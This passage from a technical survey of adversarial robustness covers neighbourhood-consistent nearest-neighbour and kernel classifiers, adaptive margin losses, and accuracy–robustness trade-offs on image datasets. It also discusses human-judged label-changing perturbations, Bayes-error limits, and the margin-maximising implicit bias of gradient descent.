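The shrunken region extends κR/(1 + κ) toward the nearest input of the other class, which is at distance R, and the full region extends R/2. The shrunken region therefore covers two thirds of the distance to the boundary in that direction when κ = 0.5, 46% when κ = 0.3 and 18% when κ = 0.1.

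The k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k training inputs closest to the query. Its accuracy approaches the Bayes optimum if k grows without limit while k/n, its share of the n training inputs, shrinks to zero. Neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth fails even when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x.

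The extra neighbours are needed because one wrong spot anywhere in the region makes x a failure. Suppose a stretch of the line contains 100,000 training inputs, each with a 60% chance of having the better label. With k = 200, at least half of a query's neighbours have the worse label about 0.26% of the time, which barely affects accuracy. But the stretch contains 500 separate groups of 200 consecutive inputs, and the chance that at least one group has the worse label on at least half its inputs is about 73%. Each such group produces a spot where the vote can go wrong, and every input whose region includes that spot is a failure. With k = 1,000, the chance that the stretch contains any such group of 1,000, even counting overlapping groups, is at most about 1 in 100,000.

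The general theorem applies to any method that weights the training inputs using their positions, but not their labels, and then takes a weighted vote. The method must reach the best accuracy in the ordinary sense. Its weight must concentrate on nearby inputs, and no single training input may have much influence, wherever the query is. The last condition comes from this counting: the logarithm of the number of different groups of neighbours that can arise must be small compared with the number of votes that effectively count. For nearest neighbours with d features, the number of groups grows no faster than roughly n^(d+3), so its logarithm grows no faster than in proportion to log n, which gives the requirement on k.

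"Nearby" here means within the smallest ball that holds a given share of the data, so the ball is smaller where the data are denser. An earlier paper, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017), uses one radius for all inputs and shows that nearest neighbours approach the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier if k is somewhat larger than √(dn log n). With d = 1 feature and n = 100,000 training inputs, √(dn log n) is more than 1,000, whereas log n is 11.5.

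Kernel classifiers give a training input at distance ρ from the point being classified a weight proportional to K(ρ/h), where the bandwidth h sets the scale. For neighbourhood consistency, K must decrease faster than any power of the distance. For example, a point in a gap might be at distance 1 from one training input and 1.5 from another. With h = 0.1, the exponential kernel K(u) = e^(−u) gives the nearer input about 148 times the weight of the farther one, and this ratio grows without limit as h shrinks. The polynomial kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²) gives the nearer input only 2.24 times the weight, and the ratio never exceeds 2.25. A larger class on the far side of the gap can then outvote the nearer class however much data there is.

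The bandwidth must also shrink slowly enough that many training inputs still vote on points in the gaps, which for the exponential kernel means more slowly than 1/log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use h = 1/(10√log n) in their experiment, which shrinks by only 29% as the sample grows from a thousand to a million.

Histogram classifiers fail altogether. They cut the input space into boxes, keep splitting any box that holds too many training inputs, and label each box by majority vote. Boxes in the gaps contain no data, so they get a default label, here negative. An empty box between 2 and 10 would be labeled negative even though the nearest inputs on both sides are positive. More data doesn't help because none of it falls in the gaps.

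### A small synthetic test

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the two kernels on points from two circles in the plane. The positive circle has radius 1. The negative circle has radius 0.2 and lies off-centre inside the positive one. The gap between them ranges from 0.3 to 1.3, so different inputs can have very different margins. Each label is wrong with probability 0.2, which limits accuracy to 80%.

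With the exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as the training set grew, though more slowly for larger κ. The polynomial kernel reached good ordinary accuracy but performed worse on the robustness regions as κ increased. Both results match the theory.

Each measurement is an average over 60 test points, 20 from each of three trials. If the true figure is 80%, sampling error alone can shift the average by about ten percentage points either way. This is precise enough to distinguish a kernel that works from one that fails badly, but not to measure how fast the good one converges. The largest regions tested extend only two thirds of the way to the boundary in the tightest direction. Computing the regions required knowing the true distribution, and the classes in the distribution tested never touch.

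### A loss that adapts to the data

In the same year, Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at the same classifier in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They call it the margin-canonical Bayes classifier and use it to define a loss. For each input, they take the largest ball around it on which the canonical classifier's label is constant. A classifier fails at the input if it mislabels the input or changes its label anywhere in that ball. This requirement is weaker than robustness on V_x. At the input 2, for example, the ball is only (1, 3), while V_x is (1, 11).

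This adaptive robust loss also depends on an unknown distribution, so Chowdhury and Urner add a version that needs only a labelled sample. They draw a ball around each sample input, with a radius equal to a constant c times the distance to the nearest sample input with a different label. The loss is the share of sample inputs for which the classifier fails to give every point in the ball that input's label. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels cannot overlap, so no point is required to have two labels.

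On the four-point line with c = ½, the radii are 1, 1, 5 and 5. The classifier with boundaries at 1 and 15 has a loss of zero. The one with boundaries at 1 and 11 fails on the input at 10, so its loss is ¼. The adaptive loss therefore distinguishes two classifiers with the same global and average margins, without anyone having to choose a radius. However, it does so by building in the preference for even splits.

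A learner can also use the same balls in training, by drawing extra points at random from each ball, giving them the label of the input at its centre, and training on the enlarged set. Chowdhury and Urner prove that nearest-neighbour classification stays consistent under this augmentation with c = ½, provided the labels contain no noise.

They also trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of ten units, on five synthetic data sets and six real ones. They set c to ⅔, a value that the theorem does not cover and that allows balls of different classes to overlap. On the synthetic set they call NNN, the error was 21% without augmentation, 9.5% with the best fixed radius and 4% with adaptive radii. On another, the error was 1.6% with the best fixed radius and 1.7% with adaptive radii, although they describe the adaptive method as always ranking first.

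On the real data sets, the adaptive network always had the lowest error or tied for it. It won outright on three of them, but only narrowly. The reported error rates are consistent with test sets of 43, 27 and 59 cases, and on each the adaptive network made one fewer mistake than its closest competitor. The experiments do support the claim that the adaptive rule performs about as well as the best fixed radius, without the need to search for that radius. Fitting a separate radius to each example is much harder when training large image networks.

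### Local and global margins as measures of complexity

The two kinds of margin also appear in work on a different threat, an attacker who plants false examples in the training data. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, design learners that give each test input a label with a guarantee that it is correct as long as the attacker has added at most b false examples and the true labelling is not too complex. One of their measures of complexity is the reciprocal of the local margin at the test input, so a labelling counts as simple if its boundary is far from that input. Another uses the global margin over the training data and the test input.

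The learner's output at 4 depends on which measure it uses. Assume nobody has tampered with the four training inputs. If 4 is negative, the true boundary must pass between 4 and the positive input at 2, so the local margin at 4 is at most 2. If 4 is positive, the nearest negative input is at 0 and the local margin can be as large as 4. The learner therefore predicts positive, and this must be right if the true local margin at 4 is more than 2. Under the global measure, the learner has to abstain because neither labelling is simpler. The close pair at 0 and 2 limits the global margin to 1 whichever label 4 gets.

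The local margin is also easier to compute. For any number of classes, the learner only has to sort the distances from the test input to the training inputs. The global margin requires finding the smallest set of training examples whose removal would leave the rest with a given margin. A matching algorithm does this efficiently for two classes, but Blum and Saless prove that the learner's problem is NP-hard for three or more.

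They also show that if the classifier can take any shape, the largest possible global margin is half the distance between the closest two inputs with different labels, and the nearest-neighbour classifier attains it. On separable training data, then, someone who cares only about the smallest margin loses nothing by using a classifier that also centres its boundary in the wider gaps. Maximizing the smallest margin conflicts with fitting the margin to each input only under some further restriction, such as requiring the boundary to be a straight line.

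### Where the classes touch

So far, empty space has separated the classes. When the classes touch, the regions V_x shrink towards zero size as x approaches the boundary. In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with η(x) = x, so the classes meet at ½ and the region of the input 0.49 ends at 0.495. The first theorem still holds, and robust accuracy on the regions V_x equals the Bayes optimal accuracy of 75%. But with a fixed radius of 0.1, no classifier can achieve robust accuracy above 64%. The best classifier has its boundary at ½, and every input between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as an error because it lies within 0.1 of that boundary.

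In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) derived the size of this loss for a broad family of distributions. They show that a classifier's robust error at radius r exceeds the Bayes error by at least half the sum of two quantities and at most the full sum. The quantities are the classifier's ordinary shortfall in accuracy and the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different predicted label. Where η crosses ½ for only a short stretch, a classifier must either ignore the crossing and lose accuracy or follow it and create a boundary with vulnerable inputs beside it.

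In the worst case, the unavoidable cost depends on how smooth η is in its least smooth direction, which an exponent β measures, and on how rarely inputs have nearly random labels, which an exponent α measures. When αβ is less than 1, the cost is of order

$$r^{\,\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

When β = 1 and α = ½, the penalty is proportional to r^0.75, so halving the radius r reduces it by only about 40%. When αβ is greater than 1, the penalty is proportional to r. Even knowing the distribution exactly does not remove it.

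The fitted regions avoid this problem because they require no protection where it would arise. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still flip the prediction for every input between 0.4 and 0.6, and a score based on V_x doesn't count most of those flips as failures. Whether that is fair depends on what makes a label correct. If someone redraws a handwritten 3 until it looks like an 8, it is an 8, and a classifier that still answered 3 would be wrong. But a malicious PDF with ten added keywords is still malicious, even if it closely resembles the harmless files around it. Labeling an input by its nearest data therefore works for the digit but not for the PDF, and the argument for a fixed attack budget is strongest in cases like the PDF.

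### Noisy labels

The regions V_x depend on the more probable label at each input, so a stray wrong label does not change them. It can change the versions computed from a finite sample. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a correctly labelled input deep inside its own class will typically have a wrongly labelled one among its nearest few neighbours. As the sample grows, those neighbours get closer, and the radius that Chowdhury and Urner's sample rule assigns to the input shrinks towards zero, even where the other class is far away.

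The nearest-neighbour classifier has the same problem. It copies each wrong label to the space around it, so with 20% noise its error against new noisy labels approaches 32%, when 20% is achievable. Kim and colleagues exclude noise by assuming that every input has a single correct class, and Chowdhury and Urner's consistency proof assumes the same. Voting among many neighbours solves the problem, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem covers that case if η is continuous. However, the regions in their theorem can't be computed without knowing the support, so a practitioner with noisy data has a method that converges to the right classifier but no reliable way to tell how large the margin at a particular input should be.

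### High dimension

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited data and include no rate of convergence. A neighbourhood consistent method must at least reach the Bayes optimal accuracy, so known limits on learning apply to it too. For α = β = 1, Zhang and colleagues' rate implies that, even without an attacker, the worst-case shortfall in accuracy decreases no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. At that rate, reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as much data with two features and a million times as much with ten.

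Suppose that at most 10% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the canonical boundary, and we want an error of roughly 10% with 90% probability. The proof of Chowdhury and Urner's augmentation theorem then requires about 66,000 examples with two features and about 2 × 10²¹ with ten. These are worst-case guarantees, and real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have features, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

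Fitting the margins to the data still requires choosing a norm, because V_x depends on which points count as near. In any norm, a finite sample makes the classes look farther apart than they are, because the nearest image of another class in the training set is at least as far away as the nearest one that could occur. A radius of half the sampled distance can therefore be too large, and any measured separation between image classes has the same upward bias.

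## Does one radius for all inputs cost accuracy?

Suppose two inputs with different labels are a distance D apart, and we want a classifier that labels both correctly and keeps its answer under every perturbation of length up to r. If D is at most 2r, no such classifier exists, because the midpoint lies within r of both inputs and can have only one label. If every pair of differently labelled inputs is more than 2r apart, balls of radius r around inputs of different classes don't overlap, so we can give every point in a ball the label of its centre. Whether a classifier can meet the radius at every input in a finite data set therefore depends only on the distance between the closest two inputs with different labels.

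When two inputs with opposite labels are less than 2r apart, robust accuracy always falls, but ordinary accuracy may not. On the four-point line, the negative input at 0 and the positive one at 2 are 2 apart. At a radius of 1.5, a classifier with boundaries at 0.4 and 15 labels all four inputs correctly and is robust at three of them, which is the maximum. At a radius of 4, a classifier that is robust at the input at 2 must answer "positive" everywhere from −2 to 6, so it gets the input at 0 wrong. A classifier that labels all four correctly is then robust at only two inputs, and reaching three requires misclassifying one. Ordinary and robust accuracy start to conflict when the two inputs are within r of each other.

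### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such pairs in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

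| Data set | Usual radius r | Required distance 2r | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

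With the real labels, every smallest distance between differently labeled images exceeds 2r. The largest radius that all training images can share is half the smallest distance between differently labeled training images, about 27/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN. The usual radius for both is 8/255.

Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. With both copies included, the smallest distance is zero, so no classifier can meet any radius at every input. Yet the duplicate forces only one error in 73,257 images. To know how much a radius reduces accuracy, we need the number of close pairs, which we can't get from the smallest distance.

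The last column is more worrying for the argument, because CIFAR-10 with random labels still has twice the separation that a radius of 8/255 requires. A classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on the training images therefore exists even for meaningless labels, which nobody could learn to predict on new images. Two photographs are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one pixel clearly differs, so almost any two distinct photographs meet this requirement.

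### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

The theory in the same paper assumes more than the measurements can establish, namely that the full classes are at least 2r apart and not just the sampled images. Yang and colleagues then give each class i the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to class } i}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest score. By the triangle inequality, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, which means that moving the input by r changes it by at most 1. At an input of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a perturbation of length r, the score for y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so y still has the lowest score, apart from a possible tie at exactly r.

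Dividing the scores by r doesn't change which one is lowest, so the classifier is the same for any r. For two separated classes, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use this same rule to give each input its own region V_x. So if the classes are separated, someone who wants one radius and someone who wants a margin fitted to each input can use the same classifier.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images, and reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. A standard network can therefore represent such a classifier, but it may not be possible to find one from the training images alone.

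### Where the accuracy goes in practice

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, adversarial training did not lower ordinary accuracy (99.3%, against 99.2% for normal training of the same small network). On CIFAR-10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points, from 93.8% to 83.5%. Under a ten-step attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 44% on the test images.

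Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. They argue that the resulting networks either have outputs that still change too fast near the data or generalise badly. The methods that gave the slowest-changing outputs were generally also the most robust, but they had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. On SVHN, one robust method with dropout reached 95.2% ordinary accuracy, close to the 96.7% of normal training. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network reached only 86.4%, against 93.9% for normal training. Wang and Liu (2025) also blame training, but they argue in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that the network learns the hardest perturbed images too thoroughly, which misplaces the boundary.

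Poor generalisation could explain a large gap between training and test accuracy, but the same gap would appear if no robust rule were accurate on new images and the network had memorised the training images.

### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution where that happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

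With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of their average matches y more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, after which all 10,000 look as if they came from the other class. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ,

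$$\text{robust accuracy at } r \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad \text{whenever } r \ge 2\eta.$$

At p = 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of unperturbed inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs gets at least four fifths of these right, and to do so it has to follow the weak features over the strong one. The attacker now makes the weak features misleading everywhere. The strong feature is still right on 95% of inputs, but the features disagree in the same way as before, so the classifier again follows the weak ones at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

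A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary and robust accuracy at any radius below 1. So even at a radius of 0.06, we lose more than four points of ordinary accuracy if we want robust accuracy to match it, and no amount of training data changes this. A large ℓ2 margin doesn't help either. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if η is at least 4/√d, a soft-margin support vector machine trained on this distribution has more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

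Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution isn't separated, because normal distributions have no edge and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, whereas real images are separated. But their measurement, the distance between the closest two inputs with different labels, would not have revealed the difference. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from this distribution, that distance would almost certainly be more than 4 in ℓ∞, since at least one of the 10,000 features would differ by that much in every such pair. A radius of 0.06 requires only 0.12. By this measure, the sample looks far better separated than CIFAR-10, even though the trade-off is proven for this distribution.

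Real images contain useful features that small perturbations can reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained on such features alone perform well above chance on medical images. Robust models in the same experiments lost ordinary accuracy, and they lost slightly more with a training radius of 8/255 than with 4/255. We would expect this loss from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, although poor generalisation could also contribute.

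### Perturbations that change the right answer

Everything so far assumes that a small perturbation leaves the correct label alone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST by asking people. Write O(x) for the label people give to x, with ⊥ for an image that fits no class. For an image x with label y, the smallest perturbation that changes the right answer has length

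$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If an image x is altered by more than this distance and a classifier still gives the answer it gave at x, it misclassifies the altered image. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

To find such images, they took 100 test digits and, for each one, searched shifted and rotated copies of the training images for the closest example of a different digit. They then altered the test digit to look more like that example, within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.3, the automated method succeeded for 21% of digits and the manual one for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

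They then tried these images on a network that provably returns the test label for 87% of the MNIST test images under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed labels that people no longer considered right.

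Undefended networks did better than adversarially trained ones on images whose label had changed. Among the successful automated examples at 0.3, an undefended network matched the human labels on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched none. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction was consistent, though, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than the undefended one.

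A person with an image editor could usually turn an MNIST test digit into a different digit within 0.4, although the table of distances seems to leave room for that radius. No test image is closer than 0.812 to a training image of another digit. These distances are large because MNIST was prepared with its digits centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so two of them usually differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixel. People can read grey strokes, but the data set has hardly any. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their examples.

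This also explains how an excessively invariant network can score well. Tidying the data creates shortcuts that are very robust but wrong. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and withstands noise of 0.4, but it doesn't define an 8. Adding shifted and rotated training images reduced the problem without removing it. Finding a better distance measure isn't easy either, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

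For photographs, the evidence at the usual radius is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, just under the 27/255 that the sampled distances allow. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations within 8/255 also "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but its evidence is informal and includes the reactions of a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognised over 80% of images perturbed at 8/255 as altered. Noticing an alteration is much easier than being misled by it, so this result doesn't show how often the right label changes.

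The right radius probably differs between photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a perturbation of small ℓ2 length can hide a small object, which changes what the picture shows. Hiding a large object takes a longer perturbation. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) assumes a minimum distance between classes, and acknowledges that this leaves out images that could belong to two classes.

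### Limits from Bayes error

If some images could belong to two classes, even the Bayes optimal classifier makes errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, ask how much a required radius adds to this error. Part of their answer is that robust accuracy can't exceed the best accuracy achievable after adding random noise of that size to the inputs. This is because a classifier that is right throughout the ball around an input is also right at a random point of that ball. Noise blends neighbouring classes, so the best achievable accuracy is usually lower with noise than without it.

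Blending alone gives only a loose upper limit on robust accuracy. In the earlier example with η(x) = x, random noise of up to 0.1 lowers the best possible accuracy from 75% to 74.7%, while the limit on robust accuracy at that radius is 64%. Zhang and Sun include a second term for inputs close to the boundary. For CIFAR-10, they calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the right answer throughout the ball. The best certified training methods reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

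That would leave little room for improvement, but the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how far the classes overlap. No two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes come within 0.212 of each other, so the overlap has to come from assumptions about images outside the sample. Yang and colleagues cite two calculations from the samples alone that put the smallest unavoidable robust error on standard data sets at zero for typical radii. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) computes a similar limit for four MNIST digits, and it rises with the radius. That limit is probably too optimistic about the digits in general, because it uses only 50 images of each.

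Zhang and Sun's *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites independent evidence of ambiguity from a relabelling project, in which human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. But a label can still be predictable when people disagree mildly about the image. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues report gets 94.78% of the test labels right, so the ordinary Bayes error can hardly be much above 5%.

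The same paper proves that the limit is higher if a classifier may be wrong on a small share of each ball. That relaxation makes sense for random noise, but a deliberate attacker will look for the points where the classifier is wrong.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that when training has unlimited data and the classifier can take any shape, the boundary of the best classifier at radius r lies close to the Bayes optimal one. Within any bounded part of the input space, the largest displacement is at most proportional to r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √r if it has corners.

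Every input within r of the boundary counts as an error, so adversarial training acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty of r per unit of boundary length, which favours shorter boundaries. Suppose the Bayes boundary in the plane has a right-angled corner, and we round it off at a scale s. The boundary gets shorter by an amount proportional to s, which reduces the penalty by about rs. The cut-off area is proportional to s², and the original class is more likely there by an amount proportional to s, so ordinary error rises by about s³. These two changes balance when s is proportional to √r.

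Morris and colleagues measure how far the boundary moves, not how much accuracy is lost. Under their assumptions, the loss is smaller than the displacement might suggest, because both labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. If a smooth boundary moves by s, the extra ordinary error is of order s². When s is proportional to the radius r, halving r cuts this extra error to about a quarter. At the corner, the extra error is of order s³, which is of order r^1.5. Robust accuracy, however, falls in proportion to r when inputs lie near the boundary.

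These rates are reassuring for small radii, but it is hard to say whether 8/255 counts as small for photographs. In the smooth case, the constant in the bound grows with the number of features. The result for finite samples needs roughly r^(−2d) examples for d features, which is about 10²⁰ for ten features and a radius of 0.1. The theorem also assumes that both classes have smoothly varying densities. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues violates this assumption because its strong feature takes only two values. Morris and colleagues describe the conflict in that construction as one among linear classifiers, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so using a more flexible one does not avoid the conflict.

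### What would settle the question

To find out whether a radius of 8/255 is small enough for photographs, researchers would have to estimate ε*(x) for a random sample of them. For each image, they would search for the smallest perturbation that makes most viewers choose another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits, and publish the distribution of lengths. The search would have to be thorough, because a closer label-changing image may exist and each length is therefore only an upper bound. If many lengths fell below 8/255, a network with perfect robust accuracy at that radius would be wrong about many images by human standards. The spread of the lengths would also show how much protection a single radius loses on the easier images, and training methods that vary the radius by image could use the same estimates.

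Even if no label changed within 8/255, the mechanism described by Tsipras and colleagues could still lower ordinary accuracy, since weak features can carry information that people don't use. Testing this requires training normal and robust networks on ever larger amounts of fresh data and measuring the gap in their ordinary accuracy. The gap should close if poor generalisation causes it, but level off above zero if robust networks have to ignore useful information. Tsipras and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment by varying the size of the training set. Adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it with the full data sets. That favours a lasting gap. But even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy 50 points lower on test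 images than on training images, so these data sets are far too small to show where the accuracy curves level off.

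## Does ordinary training produce large margins?

Ordinary training lowers a loss on unperturbed inputs, with no robustness radius and no term for the margin. Several theorems nevertheless show that it maximises a kind of margin. This is an example of implicit bias, in which the algorithm favours some solutions among many that fit the data equally well. These theorems seem to conflict with the standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues report, whose margins on the test set are all 8/255 or less. To reconcile the two, we have to look at which margin training increases and how fast.

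### Gradient descent finds the support vector machine

Logistic regression trains a linear classifier by minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y_i w·x_i)) over the training inputs. If some w classifies all of them correctly, doubling w lowers every term. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps making w longer for as long as it runs. Predictions depend only on the direction of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine. After t steps,

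$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where ŵ is that solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t. The starting point doesn't affect the limit, and neither does the step size, provided it is small enough.

Once w is long, a gradient step adds roughly the sum of e^(−y_i w·x_i) y_i x_i. Suppose one input has a margin of 1 and another a margin of 2. When w has length 10, their weights in this sum are e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the nearer input counts 22,000 times as much. As w grows, only the inputs closest to the boundary still matter, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, which is the form of the support vector machine's solution. In the limit, ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier therefore maximises the global margin.

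The theorem covers boundaries through the origin. An intercept b is usually added by giving every input an extra feature equal to 1, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². For example, with a negative input at −1 and a positive one at 5, the support vector machine puts the boundary at 2, with a margin of 3 on both sides. Gradient descent converges to w = ½ and b = −½ up to scale, which puts the boundary at 1 and reduces the global margin to 2.

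Convergence is also very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current global margin and the best possible one falls only like 1/ln t. To halve the gap, we have to double ln t, which means squaring the number of steps. The gap after a thousand steps is halved after a million steps and quartered after a trillion.

Soudry and colleagues use this slow improvement to explain something that looks like overfitting. They kept training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 long after it had fitted the training images. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its loss on validation images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while its error rate on them fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Larger weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones, so the loss can grow while the boundary improves. The experiment fits the theory, but they didn't measure margins in input space.

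### The extension to deep networks

A network Φ(θ; x) is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters θ by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they contain no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin, which for two classes is

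$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i \, y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

They start the clock when the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training input is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin, ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L for the exponential loss, never decreases. With n inputs it differs from the normalised margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^L, and this difference vanishes because the parameters grow without limit. Any direction in which the parameters settle is that of a first-order stationary point, or KKT point, of

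$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For gradient descent with finite steps, the proof requires the network to be smooth.

Lyu and Li's theorem left open whether the parameters converge to a single direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that they do under gradient flow, for networks built from the usual kinds of layer. The output at every training input, divided by ‖θ‖^L, therefore converges too. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, these normalised outputs levelled off in a version of AlexNet modified to fit the theory, and also in DenseNet, which the theory doesn't cover because it has biases and skip connections.

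For a linear classifier, a KKT point is the best solution. For deeper networks it need not be. Consider a network that multiplies two parameters to get each weight:

$$f(x) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2.$$

The data are a positive input at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). The smallest parameters that meet the constraints use only the first feature, so the boundary is at distance 2 from each input. But a₁ = b₁ = 0 and a₂ = b₂ = 1 is also a KKT point. It uses only the second feature, its normalised margin is half as large, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each input. If a₁ and b₁ start at zero, training keeps them there, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other's value. Lyu and Li say that convergence to a KKT point is perhaps the best guarantee to hope for without further assumptions.

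### A margin relative to the size of the parameters

Even the largest normalised margin can correspond to a distance in the wrong norm. The small network above and ordinary logistic regression can compute exactly the same functions, the linear classifiers through the origin. On the same two inputs, logistic regression converges to weights proportional to (2, 1), whereas the smallest parameters of the small network give weights proportional to (1, 0). Each weight in the small network is a product ab, and the smallest possible value of ½(a² + b²) for a given product is |ab|. Minimising the squared length of the parameters therefore minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which maximises the margin against ℓ∞ perturbations, a different distance from the one logistic regression maximises.

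The normalised margin gives only a lower bound on how far an attacker must move a training input. If the network with parameters scaled to length 1 has Lipschitz constant K, that bound is the normalised margin divided by K. For fully connected ReLU networks, Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin is itself a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance. The bound can be very weak, though. In their experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. They report that longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 robustness on both training and test images, so the bias towards large margins can help in practice, but we can't tell from the theorem alone how much.

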